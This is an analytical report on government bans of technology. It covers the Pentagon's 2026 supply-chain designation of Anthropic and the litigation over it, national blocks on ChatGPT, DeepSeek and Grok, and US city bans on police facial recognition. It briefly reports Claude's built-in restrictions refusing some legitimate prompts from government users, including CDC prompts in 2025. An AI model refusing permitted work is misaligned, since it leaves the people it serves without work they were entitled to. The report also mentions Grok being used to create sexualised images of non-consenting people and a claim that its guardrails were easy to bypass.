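Trump announced the ban on social media at 3:47 pm on the 27th. He told agencies to stop using Claude "immediately" but allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would bar a military supplier from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

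The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the prohibition into current and future contracts. Defense One observed that Hegseth had not explained why a supposed security risk could stay on classified networks for up to six months. Negotiations continued after the designation, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

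### How the agencies complied

Trump had announced both an immediate stop and a phase-out, so agencies could justify acting at different speeds. The court record and FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, which collected agencies' statements in early March, show what several agencies did.

| Agency | First steps | Work affected | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | Blocked Claude on 27 February | Summaries, drafting and decision support, still on trial | None named; OPM expected no effect on its functions |
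| State Department | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible | StateChat, an internal assistant with thousands of users | Other models already in StateChat |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Disabled department-wide access at once, then described this as temporary | General staff access to Claude | Divisions looked for alternatives while awaiting guidance |
| Treasury | Announced the end on 2 March and removed Claude within the week | Coding by about 100 engineers | OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, with xAI's Grok on trial |
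| NASA | Ended some access and said it would meet the six-month deadline | Two chatbots, one of them still planned | No clear replacement |

Other agencies acted within days. The Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. The agency that oversees nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's technology.

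The agencies that dropped Claude fastest were often those that depended on it least. OPM was still testing Claude, and the State Department had built StateChat to run on several models. A Treasury spokesman said his engineers' move to other tools had "proceeded easily". These accounts come from officials in the first days of a ban the president had ordered, and none of the officials measured whether staff worked more slowly or made more errors afterwards. The Pentagon, where the dispute began, gave itself about six months to stop using Claude.

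Agencies also had to find out where they were using Claude. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. It said this was almost certainly an undercount, because the inventories omit defence and national security uses and most research, and do not always name the model inside a product. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, reviewed possible cyberattacks with an Andesite AI tool that accessed Claude through Amazon's cloud.

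Contractors' trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products that contained work done with Claude's help. If a contractor's engineers had used Claude to write part of a logistics program, it was unclear whether the company had to rewrite the program before selling it to the Pentagon. The regulations under one of the two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, cover equipment that a contract requires a supplier to use, but exclude equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract". That exclusion would probably have exempted a contractor's ordinary office software, but it did not settle what to do about code that Claude had already written.

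The ban also discouraged companies outside defence. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model to serve the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions.

### The injunction of 26 March

Anthropic challenged the ban in two courts on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, may petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Anthropic filed the rest of its case, including its challenge to the president's directive, in the federal district court in San Francisco.

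Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, suspending the directive and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. If the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude". She concluded that the government had instead set out to punish Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). She delayed the injunction by seven days to let the government appeal, which it did on 2 April. It did not ask for an emergency stay, so the government-wide ban was suspended after about five weeks.

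The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, then reversed its removal of Claude. GSA (2026) said it would offer Anthropic's models in its chat tool and restore them to the government's main purchasing schedule. The injunction allowed agencies to return to Claude but did not require them to, so an agency that had already moved its engineers to Codex could keep using it. GSA gave no figures for how many agencies returned.

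### Mythos and the demand for a better model

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April, less than two weeks after the injunction. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing the model outside the company, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from around that time that the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies' use of the model and that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it.

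NASA was not defying the ban, because the injunction had already suspended the president's directive. The NSA's use of Mythos was harder to reconcile with the ban, because the agency belongs to the Defense Department and the D.C. Circuit had refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation. The news reports do not establish how widely the NSA used the model or on what authority, but it was still using it when the June export order cut off access.

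The Treasury could replace Claude within a week because several companies sold good coding tools. Mythos was harder to replace if it was as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic claimed, and an agency without it risked missing flaws that an attacker might find. Officials therefore had a practical reason to deal with a company that the Pentagon called an unacceptable threat. Seeking to work with Anthropic also hurt the government in court, where Judge Lin noted that it had offered no evidence explaining why it would do so if it really believed the threat was intolerable.

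### Why the § 3252 designation fell

Judge Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, six months after the directive. She held that the definition of a supply chain risk in § 3252 covers secret attacks, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms does not meet it. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. Congress passed what became § 3252 in 2010 out of concern that hostile suppliers could compromise military technology.

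The government's factual case had weakened since March. Michael had warned in a four-page memorandum justifying the designation that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could try the same thing, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new Claude model before using it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

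Lin found that the designation also broke the required procedure. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained no such discussion. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company.

On the constitutional claims, she ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memorandum was some of the best evidence of retaliation, because it listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. His email of 4 March also made it hard to believe that the Pentagon feared sabotage.

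Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not argued it fully enough. She also ruled for HHS, NASA and three other agencies on a claim that they had issued unlawful orders, since the record showed only interim steps. On the same claim, she ruled against OPM and the Treasury, which had announced a definite end to their use of Claude.

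Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic was the easiest part to strike down. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin made her injunction permanent but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### Why the § 4713 designation survived

The second statute, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, is broader because it covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation under this law.

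Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic read the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" as limiting the whole definition to suppliers with bad motives. The majority disagreed because people can also manipulate a product for good reasons. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but they considered its motives irrelevant. They also said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the other statute.

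The majority also relied on Claude's past behaviour. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court found built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The California record describes one such episode in 2025, when the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin saw no sign of malice or negligence, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit considered the absence of malice irrelevant because a model that refuses a necessary task does not meet its user's needs, whatever its developer intended.

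The two courts also disagreed about free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. The Pentagon had reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

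Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic's conduct met the statutory definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Whitford (2026) reports in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* that she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

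The majority's reading fits the word "manipulate", but it is very broad. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the same reasoning could make any developer a supply chain risk if the Pentagon objected to a refusal. An update for contractors from The National Law Review (2026) warns that American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs may now face a power traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers.

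The rulings conflict less in practice than in their reasoning. Both courts accept that the Pentagon may stop using Claude. The § 4713 designation also bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, which the Pentagon could not have achieved just by cancelling its own agreement with Anthropic. If Hegseth had relied on § 3252 alone, that prohibition would have ended in August.

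### What remains barred

The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their military work. Contractors may have to certify that they comply and must look for indirect uses, such as a subcontractor's software that runs on Claude. The designation does not cover their other business, so a company that builds radar for the air force and software for hospitals can use Claude for the hospital software. Civilian agencies may also buy Claude, and the public was never subject to the ban.

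The Pentagon's 180-day removal period ended on 1 September, but ETV Bharat, reporting on the ruling later that month, still described the removal as continuing. It is therefore uncertain how much of the Pentagon's earlier use has stopped, and the reports about the NSA suggest that this may differ between the department's agencies.

The financial damage is also uncertain. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That estimate assumed the wider measures would return. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it quoted Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The court also cited evidence that the company's refusal had won it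 customers, including evidence that it had risen to second place in an app store's rankings, possibly Apple's.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remained in force while the court considered the request, so contractors still had to comply with it.

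## National blocks on chatbots: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

The Pentagon can enforce its ban on Claude through its contracts, but a government that blocks a consumer chatbot usually has no contract with the foreign company that runs it, and people there can often still reach the service through a VPN. Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and restricted DeepSeek in 2025, South Korea stopped new downloads of DeepSeek's app in 2025, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026. All of these measures except Italy's restriction on DeepSeek ended within eleven weeks, after the company changed its service or promised to.

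### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT, the American company OpenAI's chatbot, had a bug and a leak of personal data. Press reports of the bug led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an investigation, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). The authority's president issued an urgent order against OpenAI on 30 March, and the authority ratified the order on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

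The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. It restricted only OpenAI's processing of data from people in Italy, but a chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user types, so the order amounted to a ban on the service. According to La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia* (2023), the two main grounds were that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and that it had no legal basis for gathering personal data on a massive scale to train its models.

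The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to explain what it was doing to comply. OpenAI cut off users in Italy itself, without waiting for network operators to block the site, and told the authority that it would cooperate, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports.

On 11 April the Garante listed the measures it wanted and offered to suspend the order if OpenAI adopted them by 30 April, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). ChatGPT was available in Italy again on 28 April, four weeks after the authority announced the block. In response to the order, OpenAI made its privacy policy and an existing opt-out form easier to find, and added a form that let people across the EU, not only in Italy, refuse the use of their data for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

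These changes addressed the complaint about missing information better than the complaint about training, because an opt-out form lets people object but does not settle whether OpenAI was entitled to the data it had already used. The Garante returned to that question in November 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision it announced on 20 December. Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the authority found the company had trained ChatGPT on users' data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI also had to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025).

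A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, which removed both penalties. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the decision the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe. The court ruled on jurisdiction alone and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Under the GDPR, one national authority takes the lead on a company that operates across the EU, and Ireland's had become the lead authority for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*. The urgent order of 2023 produced visible changes within a month, but the full investigation took 19 months from that order to reach a decision, which the court then annulled without ruling on the training data.

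### How Italian programmers reacted

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Monash University economists Kreitmeir and Raschky used Italy's sudden block to study how programmers coped without ChatGPT. They collected the public activity of 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Of these users, 1,786 were in Italy and 6,407 were in Austria and France, where ChatGPT remained available. Their main measure was whether a user published a release on a given day. A release is a finished version of a program that others can install.

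They compared the Monday and Tuesday before the block with the Monday and Tuesday after it, then subtracted the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy. This removes the effect of anything that influenced programmers in all three countries equally. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the daily chance of a release fell by about 1 percentage point in Italy and rose by 0.2 points in the other two countries. The average chance was 2.4 percent, so the 1.2-point difference amounts to a fall of about half. Over the next three working days the gap shrank to 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from random variation. Users who listed no organisation showed no significant change in either period.

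The fall of one half depends on very few people. About 960 of the Italians listed an organisation, so a drop of 1.2 points means roughly a dozen fewer of them published a release each day. The margin of error puts the drop between about 0.2 and 2.2 points, or between a tenth and nine tenths of normal output. Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined three broader measures of activity, and none fell significantly. GitHub actions that ChatGPT does not help with, such as adding a member to a project, did not change, which supports their result.

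The same paper measured attempts to get around Italy's ChatGPT block. It used data from other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the block. Google reports searches on a scaled index, whose points are not percentages of people or of searches. On 3 April, the first working day of the block, actual searches were 52.2 points above the estimate. The gap faded over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points for the week. One type of connection to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9.4 percent over the week, but ordinary Tor connections hardly changed.

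Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers lost about two days while they found a way around the block, then went back to work as before. The data are consistent with this account but do not prove it. The VPN searches and Tor connections came from the whole Italian public, and the economists could not see whether the programmers whose output recovered were using ChatGPT again. People also stop searching for a VPN when they give up, so a fall in searches would not show that they had found one.

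Later work has weakened the finding about output. In June 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, whose abstract no longer mentions output falling by half. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) then followed programmers through the whole block and the month after it.

| Study | Users | Compared with | Period | Output in Italy |
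|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 | Austria, France | 2 working days before and after, then 3 more | Releases down about 50% for two days among users with an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days before and after | No significant overall change; less experienced users produced more |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after | Down 6.4% overall and 15.2% among novices |

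The two later studies contradict each other about beginners. In the 2024 paper, the chance that a less experienced user did productive work on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 23 percent, and project owners accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code whose errors they missed, though they add that it may just have distracted them. Bonabi and colleagues found that novices lost the most and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. They attribute the disagreement to the short period the earlier study covered.

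That cannot be the whole explanation, because their own data already show output down 8.7 percent in the first week. The studies also define beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted everyone who had joined GitHub since 2017, about half their sample, while Bonabi's team counted only the newest quarter. The 2024 paper mainly records whether a user was active on a given day, and the 2025 paper how much the user did. The two teams also disagree about whether Italians could use the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Kreitmeir and Raschky say both remained accessible, whereas Bonabi's team gives European launch dates for both that fall after the study period.

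Programmers' average loss of output over the four-week block was not much smaller than their loss in the first week, which suggests that most of them did not regain access within days. Programmers are better equipped than most people to set up a VPN, so other Italians were probably less successful at getting around the block. Bonabi and colleagues also report that searches for VPNs returned to their earlier level once the block ended, a sign that many of the searchers had wanted ChatGPT. None of the three papers measures how many Italians kept using ChatGPT during the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid VPNs on their networks, so evasion may have been easier at home than at work.

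### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025 the Garante used the same kind of order against DeepSeek. It limited the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies that run the chatbot, which people had downloaded millions of times within a few days, according to Garante Privacy (2026). The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores at about the same time. Unlike OpenAI, the companies did not offer to cooperate. They told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. ChatGPT had returned within weeks by agreement with the authority, but DeepSeek did not.

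DeepSeek's suspension in South Korea was closer to a negotiated pause than to a deployment ban. In February 2025 the company agreed with the country's privacy regulator to suspend new downloads of its app while it worked on complying with Korean law. Existing users kept the app, and the website still worked. Downloads resumed in late April.

Neither measure covered every use of DeepSeek's main models, because DeepSeek had also published their weights. A law firm in Milan, for example, can download the weights and run the model on its own server. The firm's prompts never reach DeepSeek's companies, so an order about how those companies handle Italian data does not apply. Other businesses can offer the same model to the public from servers in Europe, and are responsible for how they handle users' data.

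If a regulator's concern is data going to China, users who switch to a local copy of DeepSeek do little damage and may even help, because their prompts no longer go there. The switch would matter far more if the regulator objected to the model's false answers or its help in writing malicious code, because the local copy would do the same harm as the app. The American order of October 2026 covered DeepSeek's models themselves, but only in the government's own offices.

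### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. Around the turn of 2026, users were asking it to alter photographs of women to show them in revealing clothing, so the harm fell mostly on people who were not using the chatbot. Victims attacked X for allowing sexualised images made without consent, including images of minors (Fortune, 2026).

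Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, wrote to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January to demand technical safeguards. X replied on 7 and 9 January, but mainly described how users could report existing images. The regulator considered the replies insufficient because they did not address risks in the tool's design, according to the national news agency Bernama. On 9 January X restricted image generation to paying users.

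The next day, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok (Nangoy, 2026). Malaysia followed on 11 January and said that its block would last until X had effective safeguards. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January (RSIS, 2026).

Malaysian officials met representatives of X on 21 January and lifted the 12-day restriction on 23 January. Digital Policy Alert's *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application* (2026) records that the MCMC promised to keep monitoring Grok. Bernama (2026) reports that the regulator relied on X's explanations and "initial confirmation" that it had installed the required measures. The MCMC did not specify the measures (Daily Tribune, 2026), so outsiders could not check them. When it imposed the block, the MCMC also appointed lawyers to begin proceedings but did not name the charges.

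Indonesia's block lasted three weeks, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). On 1 February the communications ministry announced that it was restoring access on conditions. X had promised in writing to strengthen its technical safeguards, limit some features, tighten its internal rules and respond to incidents, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). These promises are more detailed than the Malaysian announcement but set no measurable standard, such as the share of forbidden requests that Grok must refuse.

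It is uncertain whether the harm stopped. On 15 January X told Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, that it had taken measures to prevent the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but kept its investigation open. The Malaysian and Indonesian announcements rely on what X told officials and cite no independent test of Grok. Chew Han Ei, a policy researcher at the National University of Singapore, told Fortune on 12 January that Grok's guardrails were "easy to bypass". This was before most of the changes, so the remark was a reason to test Grok but doesn't show whether those changes worked.

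The dates also make it hard to credit the two blocks with the changes. X had restricted image generation before either block began, and it announced the stronger measures three days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Britain had not blocked Grok but could fine X under its online safety law. The blocks may have added to the pressure on X, or X may have been responding mainly to Britain and the bad publicity.

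### When a short block works

In a 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky argued that such blocks are often ineffective, because people get around them with VPNs, and harmful, because they disrupt work in the meantime. Their argument depends on how many people evade the block, but the Italian figures show only that interest in evasion rose sharply. A block can still put much of its pressure on a provider when many people evade it. If a chatbot has a million users in a country and 200,000 of them install a VPN, the company still loses 800,000 users and has reason to negotiate. It can ignore the regulator only if nearly everyone evades the block.

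How much evasion matters also depends on whom the ban protects. Italians who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT in April 2023 mostly put their own data at risk, but a single Malaysian user of Grok could harm many other people, so Malaysia's block would have needed to stop nearly everyone. Even full compliance in Malaysia would not have prevented a user in Canada from digitally undressing a Malaysian woman in a photograph. A change to Grok itself could protect her, so a national block on such a tool is more useful as pressure on the provider than as a barrier. The European Union has since chosen to prohibit AI-generated intimate imagery by law.

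The evidence that short blocks succeed by changing the product is strongest for ChatGPT. The Garante published its demands with a deadline, OpenAI met enough of them to return, and anyone could see the new forms. The evidence is weaker for Grok, because regulators accepted measures without describing them in enough detail for others to test. When Fable 5 returned on conditions in July 2026, Anthropic published a success rate for the new classifier, although it had measured that rate itself.

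The companies behind DeepSeek did not want the Italian market enough to accept the regulator's authority, so its order could push them out but not make them change the product. South Korea got DeepSeek to negotiate while existing users kept their access. When a provider wants to return, the regulator has the most influence before it lifts the block. Indonesia and Malaysia can block Grok again if X breaks its promises, but they would first need to detect the breach. The Garante is now less able to repeat its action against ChatGPT, because Ireland's authority is the lead regulator for OpenAI and the Rome court has already annulled one Italian decision for that reason.

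## City bans on police facial recognition in the United States

By May 2024, 21 American cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to ban police facial recognition, according to a trade association's count that MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post. Officers in San Francisco, Austin and New Orleans kept seeking matches from other agencies or from a private camera network, even though a city's ban binds its own staff and so should be easier to enforce than a block on a foreign chatbot.

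Facial recognition software reduces a photograph of a face to a set of measurements and compares them with those of other faces in a database. It returns a list of candidates with a likelihood for each, rather than a certain match, according to ABA Journal's *As facial recognition software becomes more ubiquitous*. Police mostly use it after a crime, to identify someone caught on camera. Live facial recognition checks everyone who passes a camera against a watch list, and European Union law prohibits most police use of it in public.

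### What San Francisco, Austin and New Orleans forbade

San Francisco passed the first city ban in May 2019. The Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019) made it unlawful for city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology or any information obtained from it. A department that received a result without asking for it did not violate the ordinance as long as it logged the result in its annual surveillance report.

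The board amended the ban that December, in *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019). The amendment let departments own devices with built-in facial recognition that they cannot delete, such as phones that unlock by face, as long as they do not use the feature. It also limited the ban to facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". The police department's spokesman has said that asking another force for a search violates the ordinance, although this wording, read literally, might not cover a search that a neighbouring force runs on its own computer. That reading would leave the rule about logging unsolicited results with little purpose.

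In June 2020, two weeks after the murder of George Floyd, Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020) barred the city from using facial recognition, or information obtained from it, for criminal investigation or surveillance. The city could still buy a system, but only with the council's approval. The resolution, which dealt with policing more broadly, also restricted tear gas and chokeholds.

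New Orleans passed a ban later that year, a month after a local news site revealed that police were obtaining facial recognition searches from the FBI and the state police despite years of denials. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* reports that the council voted 6–1 for an ordinance covering both the technology and information derived from it.

| City | Buying a system | Using one | Using others' results | Enforcement |
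|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | Forbidden, apart from unused built-in features | Forbidden | Forbidden if requested; allowed if unsolicited and logged | Annual reports; lawsuits after 30 days' notice |
| Austin, 2020 | Allowed with council approval | Forbidden for policing, except in imminent danger | Forbidden for policing, with the same exception; inadvertent receipt needs the city manager's approval | Reports to council and public; no penalty or right to sue |
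| New Orleans, 2020 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the city neither requested nor knew of the search | A data protection officer in each department that uses surveillance technology |

All three bans therefore covered results as well as equipment, so officers who had outsiders run searches for them could not generally claim that the bans did not cover those searches.

### The case for the bans and against them

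San Francisco's supervisors wrote that facial recognition's danger to civil rights substantially outweighed its supposed benefits. They expected the technology to worsen racial injustice and expose residents to continuous government monitoring. Fortune (2019) describes an earlier surveillance error in the city, in which six officers forced a woman to her knees at gunpoint because of a flawed licence-plate reader. The city later paid $500,000 to settle lawsuits.

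*Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) cites federal tests in which facial recognition produced more false matches for Asian and African American faces, and more still for African American women. By May 2024, seven Americans, six of them Black, had sued over wrongful arrests involving the technology. In another well-known error, Louisiana police had Randal Reid arrested in Georgia on a false match. He spent nearly a week in jail for a crime in a state he had never visited.

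Opponents of the bans replied that better rules could prevent such arrests. Stop Crime SF, a residents' group, wanted a moratorium in San Francisco because a permanent ban would rule out future uses such as finding a kidnapped child or a missing person with dementia. Shaun Ferguson, the New Orleans police superintendent, compared a match to a tip from someone who recognises a face in the news. He said that such tips are sometimes wrong too, and that his officers did not arrest anyone on a match alone. He and some council members asked for time to write a policy first. Others, including Councillor Helena Moreno, now the mayor, answered that the city should ban the technology until it had a policy.

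Businesses lobbied harder where a ban reached beyond the police. Portland, Oregon, also prohibited facial recognition in private places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) reports that Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city, which it had never lobbied before. Associations of banks, hotels and retailers sought exemptions, but the council granted only one, for uses that other laws require.

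### Searches by neighbouring police

MacMillan found that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked other forces to run photographs through facial recognition for them. In San Francisco, two officers made at least five requests in 2020 and 2021 while looking for suspects in robberies, stabbings and an assault. They asked the police in nearby Daly City and a fusion centre, an office through which local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. None of the searches returned a match.

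Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches from the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. Leander subscribed to Clearview AI, a company whose database holds billions of photographs taken from social media and other websites. In at least six cases, Austin officers had emailed Leander to explicitly request a search. In at least seven others, the documents do not make clear whether anyone in Austin had requested the results. Some of the searches produced suspects. Prosecutors charged one man with aggravated assault after an Austin officer wrote back "That's him!", and charged another with an armed robbery that he denies committing.

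Neither city had authorised the searches. San Francisco's police spokesman conceded that the five requests broke the ordinance but would not say whether the officers had been disciplined. The city took no action against the department. Austin's police department promised to review its cases.

The two counts show that some officers knew where to get a search and were willing to ask for one, but not how common the practice was. San Francisco's number comes from the department's own annual report and Austin's from emails and anonymous sources, so both could easily miss a request made by telephone. There is also no count from before the bans for comparison. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reports that San Francisco's police had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017, two years before the city banned it. The ban therefore did not end a large existing programme, though it may have prevented a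 later purchase.

Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, said officers commonly sent other agencies a flier with a suspect's picture, and an agency with the software might then run a search without being asked. The department called this claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory". In one 2020 case, the regional fusion centre did send a match in reply to a bulletin. Police said that officers had already recognised the suspect and had not requested a search. The centre's director, Mike Sena, said his analysts always pass on a lead when they find one. An officer who knows this can get a search without requesting it.

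Court cases seldom reveal such searches. Police treat a match as a lead, then build the case on witnesses or other evidence, and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell the defendant how the investigation began. In Jacksonville, Florida, which had no ban, Willie Allen Lynch's lawyer learned only eight days before trial that software had identified Lynch as a drug seller. The trial court refused to make prosecutors hand over the other faces the software had listed as possible matches, and in 2018 an appeals court upheld Lynch's conviction.

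Some cities' bans allow police to use facial recognition searches run by outside organizations. The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said, or the wording suggested, that police could still receive matches from elsewhere. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and software run by other government bodies, and Ricky Burgess, a council member, told his colleagues that it would not stop facial recognition. Pittsburgh's police were using this exemption, unlike Austin's officers, who were evading a ban that covered what they did. Police in Madison, Wisconsin, said they could accept matches from businesses. The police chief in Northampton, Massachusetts, said the same, but the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) pointed out that the law there forbids spending any staff time on facial recognition.

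### New Orleans from ban to permission

The full ban in New Orleans lasted less than two years. In July 2022, with the city leading the country in murders, the council voted 4–2 to let police request facial recognition when investigating violent crimes. POLICE Magazine (2022) reports that Mayor LaToya Cantrell and several civic groups supported the change. The ACLU of Louisiana said that the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted they had no evidence that the change would reduce violence.

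The council had planned to require officers to get a judge's approval for each request. The criminal court's judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough, and the council dropped the requirement before passing further rules in August, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

ASIS's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* describes the procedure police could still use. An investigator first had to exhaust other ways of identifying the suspect and obtain a supervisor's permission. The photograph then went to a state fusion centre, where several examiners had to independently agree on a match. The ordinance also prohibited facial recognition as a general tool for tracking people in public.

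Officers hardly used this procedure. A federal audit counted 19 requests in 2023, one of which produced a match that helped investigators. Several officers told the auditors they were reluctant to ask again because answers came slowly and earlier requests had rarely found anyone, and by then officers had a faster source.

### Project NOLA's live alerts

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded Project NOLA in 2009 as a non-profit camera network. It has about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other private property. In 2022 he added live facial recognition, which now runs on about 200 of them. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* reports that the system looks for about 250 people. Some are wanted by the authorities, and Lagarde tracks others on his own initiative because he believes they are involved in serious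 crime.

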